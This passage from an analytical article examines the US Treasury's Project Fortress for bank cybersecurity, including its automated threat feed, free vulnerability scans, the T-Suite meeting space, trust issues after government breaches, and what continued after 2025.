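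He also spoke early, calling the project a model three months before the group published these guides. In April 2024 he could point to executives and regulators working together, but to hardly any bank whose systems had become safer as a result.

The partners planned monthly meetings on how the sector could use AI and how to narrow the capability gap. ABA Banking Journal's account includes no deadlines or planned publications. Project Fortress, which the Treasury announced three weeks later, was much more concrete.

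### What was in Project Fortress?

At the ABA webinar, Williams reports, Conklin called Project Fortress "a menu of options" for institutions of every size. Deputy Secretary Adeyemo described it to the banks in a letter that Egan saw (*Treasury launches ‘Project Fortress,’ an alliance with banks against hackers*). He admitted that the government had historically focused on larger institutions.

One reason for the programme was a 2023 cyberattack on the New York arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, which disrupted trading in US government debt. A source told Egan that the hackers had used three vulnerabilities that US officials already knew about. Better information sharing might have prevented the attack, although a bank that knows about a flaw may still not patch it in time.

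The programme's core was the threat feed, which sends signs of known attacks straight to banks' security systems. The other three parts were free scans, a place to meet and a threat to attackers.

CISA scans a bank's internet-facing systems for flaws that attackers already exploit and sends the bank a weekly report. Benda said in National Mortgage News' *Treasury, banking groups band together to fight cyberattacks* that banks could use the results with their existing staff. The Treasury receives a monthly summary of common flaws, but regulators do not learn which bank has which flaw. This probably makes banks more willing to sign up, since few would want to give their examiner a list of their weaknesses. The Treasury used the service too, and Conklin got a weekly email about its public-facing systems "so I know where our weak spots are".

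The meeting place is the Treasury Cyber Collaboration Suite, or T-Suite, in downtown Washington. The Treasury Department's *2024 U.S. Government Programs and Services for Financial Sector Security and Resiliency* (2024) describes it as a space where intelligence officers, OCCIP and industry staff with security clearances can work together. Conklin said it would host both classified and unclassified exchanges and allow "more strategic conversations". It is probably most useful to large banks. OCCIP nominated 308 people for clearances in 2023 and 2024, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury’s Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026). The sector has thousands of institutions, so most small banks presumably have nobody who can attend a classified briefing.

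Adeyemo made the threat to attackers, promising in his letter "offensive actions" using the Treasury's national security tools and law enforcement. That week, the US imposed sanctions on Dmitry Khoroshev, a leader of the LockBit ransomware gang, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury Department launches cybersecurity initiative for financial services* (2024). American prosecutors also charged him. Conklin had once chosen sanctions targets himself, but his published quotations on Project Fortress are all about defence.

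### The Friday-evening email

Conklin used a recent failure to explain why banks needed the feed. Early in 2024, the Treasury learned of a threat to financial institutions and emailed a warning late on the Friday evening of a holiday weekend. Many banks did not receive it until Tuesday. By then, the threat had affected more than 30 institutions.

This is Williams's paraphrase, and it does not name the threat or explain what "affected" means. Some of the 30 may have been hit before the Treasury sent the email, so a faster warning might not have saved them all. But the basic problem is clear enough, since attackers work at weekends and the warning depended on somebody at each bank reading an email and acting on it.

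Moraru and Kroeger, in *Treasury and PNNL threat data now available for Financial sector customers*, describe how the feed avoids that wait. PNNL is the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a research centre of the Department of Energy. With the Treasury's other sources added, the process works like this:

1. Sensors on monitored networks detect a suspicious web address. The Treasury also draws on declassified intelligence, foreign partners, more than 40 open-source feeds, and banks that choose to contribute.
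2. Analysts at PNNL and elsewhere check that the address is malicious.
3. The Treasury and PNNL publish it in a feed on Cloudflare's platform.
4. A bank with permission to use the feed sets a rule in Cloudflare Gateway, the company's filtering product, to block the addresses on it.
5. When an employee clicks on a link to one of those addresses, her computer first has to look up the site in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. Gateway refuses the lookup, so the page does not load.

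The bank sets the rule once, and the rule then covers new addresses as they arrive. On the holiday weekend, a bank with the feed could have blocked the attackers' sites while its security staff were at home, if the warning included addresses to block.

Conklin said the feed "takes the human layer and the email gap time issue out of it". That is true at the bank's end, but government staff still have to declassify intelligence and check each address, so the feed will have no new information to send if they stop work on Friday evening.

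Warnings to the financial sector could still be delayed after the feed launched. On December 30, 2024, the Treasury's security centre gave OCCIP a set of threat indicators, but OCCIP did not send the resulting notice to the sector until January 3, after the New Year holiday. The Treasury Office of Inspector General does not specify whether the feed carried the indicators sooner. If it did, subscribers had them up to four days before everyone else; otherwise, the problem Conklin described had recurred more than seven months after the feed's launch.

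### What the feed cannot stop

At first, a bank could get the feed only through Cloudflare, which charged nothing extra for it but required the bank to be a Gateway customer. Finextra's *Dept of Treasury enlists Cloudflare to provide threat intel to financial services* quotes Conklin as saying at the launch that automated data would give "critical support to our smallest financial institutions", but a small bank with another provider would have to pay for a new product or wait. Conklin told the webinar that the Treasury was looking for a second provider, and no announcement of one has turned up.

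The feed also blocks only addresses that somebody has already reported, so it does not help the first victim of a newly found flaw. It may help later victims if the attacker keeps using the same addresses, but new web addresses are cheap and an attacker can change them often. The feed cannot block a deepfake phone call, which involves no malicious website. The ABA's planned exchange of suspicious account numbers suits that kind of fraud better.

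Even for known threats, the filter controlled only which sites a bank's employees could reach. It did not stop outsiders from attacking the bank's own website or servers. Cloudflare planned to extend the feed to its firewalls, which would cover some of that inbound traffic.

Automatic blocking also makes mistakes more harmful. An analyst can ignore a bad tip sent by email, but a filter blocks whatever is on the list, including a supplier's website added by mistake. The Treasury's security centre chose not to use a similar automated service from the Department of Homeland Security in 2023 and 2024 because too many of the indicators were useless to the centre. It told the inspector general that fewer checks on uploads let more bad indicators through. PNNL's checks therefore seem worth some delay, especially as the feed draws on so many open sources.

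The feed can still help, because phishing links are among the most common ways criminals get into a bank's systems, and small banks are the least likely to have someone on duty to block them by hand. But it defends against repeated attacks, and AI makes it easier for criminals to vary their attacks.

### How many banks used it?

A person familiar with the matter told Egan that more than 800 participants from the financial sector had signed up for the scans by the launch in May 2024. Some may have joined before Project Fortress existed, since CISA offers the service to any critical infrastructure organisation.

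No comparable figure for the feed has turned up. The chief executive of BNY, one of the largest American banks, told Egan he was "proud to be an early adopter" of Project Fortress, but the Treasury had designed it with smaller institutions in mind. Mary Beth Quist of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors told National Mortgage News that the project was "only as successful as the banks that are using it". In September 2024, Conklin and Adeyemo were still discussing with bank chief executives how larger institutions could help extend the project's support to smaller ones, according to the Treasury.

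The closest thing to an evaluation is the inspector general's March 2026 audit. The auditors reviewed 122 threat warnings from 2023 and 2024, found no personal or classified information in them, and judged the Treasury's sharing adequate and timely. They were checking compliance with a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, and did not measure how many banks acted on a warning or how many attacks the warnings prevented.

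The Treasury told GAO, Congress's audit office, in January 2023 that it would develop metrics on threat sharing and its effectiveness. By April 2024 the Treasury had mapped how information flows through the sector but had not finished the wider work. Without such metrics, Project Fortress looks like a sensible design whose results nobody outside the government can judge.

### Would banks trust the government with their data?

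The feed becomes more useful if banks report what they see, but two government breaches gave them reason to hesitate. In December 2024 the Treasury revealed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had entered its network through an outside provider. In February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) discovered that hackers had been reading its email. They probably had access to about 148,000 messages, going back to roughly May 2023.

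The OCC breach led JPMorgan and BNY to pause electronic transfers to the agency, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). Banking Dive reported that Bank of America had done the same, citing The Wall Street Journal, and that Citi had not. Some banks learned how serious the breach was only from the press, so once again banks heard about a threat too late.

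There is no similar evidence for the Treasury. SIFMA (2025), a securities industry group, joined the ABA and two other trade groups in a letter to Bessent. The letter cited both breaches as signs of weak government security, but the pause it described concerned only the OCC. The groups wanted banks to keep their most sensitive data on their own systems, where regulators could inspect it. They also wanted agencies to warn affected firms within 72 hours of a breach.

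Banks must give the OCC confidential details of their finances and security weaknesses, but contributing to the Treasury's feed is voluntary, and a report of a malicious web address reveals much less about the bank. BNY could therefore be an early adopter of Project Fortress and still stop sending files to the OCC. OCCIP told the inspector general that it had met no reluctance from private firms in 2023 and 2024, unlike in earlier years, and credited an agreement among regulators on how to treat non-public information. That period ended before the OCC breach came to light, so OCCIP's account doesn't show whether trust fell afterwards.

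### Asking the banks what they needed

Conklin also wanted banks to help shape policy. In Seattle in June 2024, he urged them to respond to the Treasury's request for comments on AI in financial services, and said it was critical to hear from "our largest to especially our smallest institutions". He encouraged banks to write in themselves, though they could also contribute to the ABA's work, ABA Banking Journal reported. The Treasury planned to use the responses in future policy and guidance.

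The written consultation was a reasonable way to make up for the small number of interviews behind the Treasury AI report, but it favored banks with policy departments, which can easily send a letter. A community bank with no AI specialist may not know what to ask for. A trade association can speak for such banks, but it will tend to understate their differences.

The Treasury published the resulting report in December 2024, when the administration that had asked the questions had about a month left to act on it.

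### What survived under Trump?

The cooperation continued after Conklin and the administration he served had left office. In February 2026 the Treasury began releasing six resources on AI from a new Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, which brought together financial executives and federal and state regulators. The group was a partnership between the FSSCC and the same regulators' committee that had worked on the cloud. William Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, had spoken for the cloud project in 2024 and was now an executive member of the AI group. The group closely resembled the model Conklin had described, whether or not it grew out of his monthly meetings.

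The Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* lists governance, data practices, transparency, fraud and digital identity as subjects, all of which the Treasury AI report had raised in 2024. Cory Wilson, who by then held Conklin's cyber job, said the resources would help "particularly small and mid-sized institutions". The resources offered practical advice rather than "prescriptive requirements", so the work was still not regulatory in the ordinary sense.

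The T-Suite is also still running. Its services now include weekly intelligence contacts and urgent warnings to individual firms, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Cyber Collaboration Suite (T-Suite)*. Direct warnings fill part of the gap left by the feed because they can cover a new method of attack that has no web address to block. In April 2026, OCCIP also offered cryptocurrency and other digital asset firms free access to the threat information it was already sharing with banks, according to *Treasury Launches Cybersecurity Information Sharing Initiative for the Digital Asset Industry*.

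Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, thought this was far from enough. In a letter to Bessent on June 3, 2026, she complained that he had "merely convened a meeting" with the heads of big banks about Mythos while the administration weakened CISA and bank supervision (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She asked him to say by June 16 whether the Treasury had studied the effects of the CISA cuts on its work with the sector.

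CISA, which runs the scans for Project Fortress, had lost almost a third of its staff by June 2025. But Warren does not show that the scans stopped or got worse, and an August 2025 article she cites still listed them among the services available to banks. Scanning is largely automatic, so the staff cuts may do less harm to the scans than to the help a bank gets after one finds a problem.

Warren's objection on supervision is stronger. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had proposed a narrower definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", under which examiners could act on a weakness only if it was likely to cause a bank material financial harm. The agencies accepted that poor cybersecurity could still qualify, but Warren replied that examiners would struggle to show that harm was likely when nobody had yet exploited a flaw. AI makes this problem worse because attackers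 can now exploit a flaw much sooner after finding it. Banks can also decline everything Conklin's programme offered, and examiners are among the few people who can press a bank that has neither used the free tools nor bought anything better.
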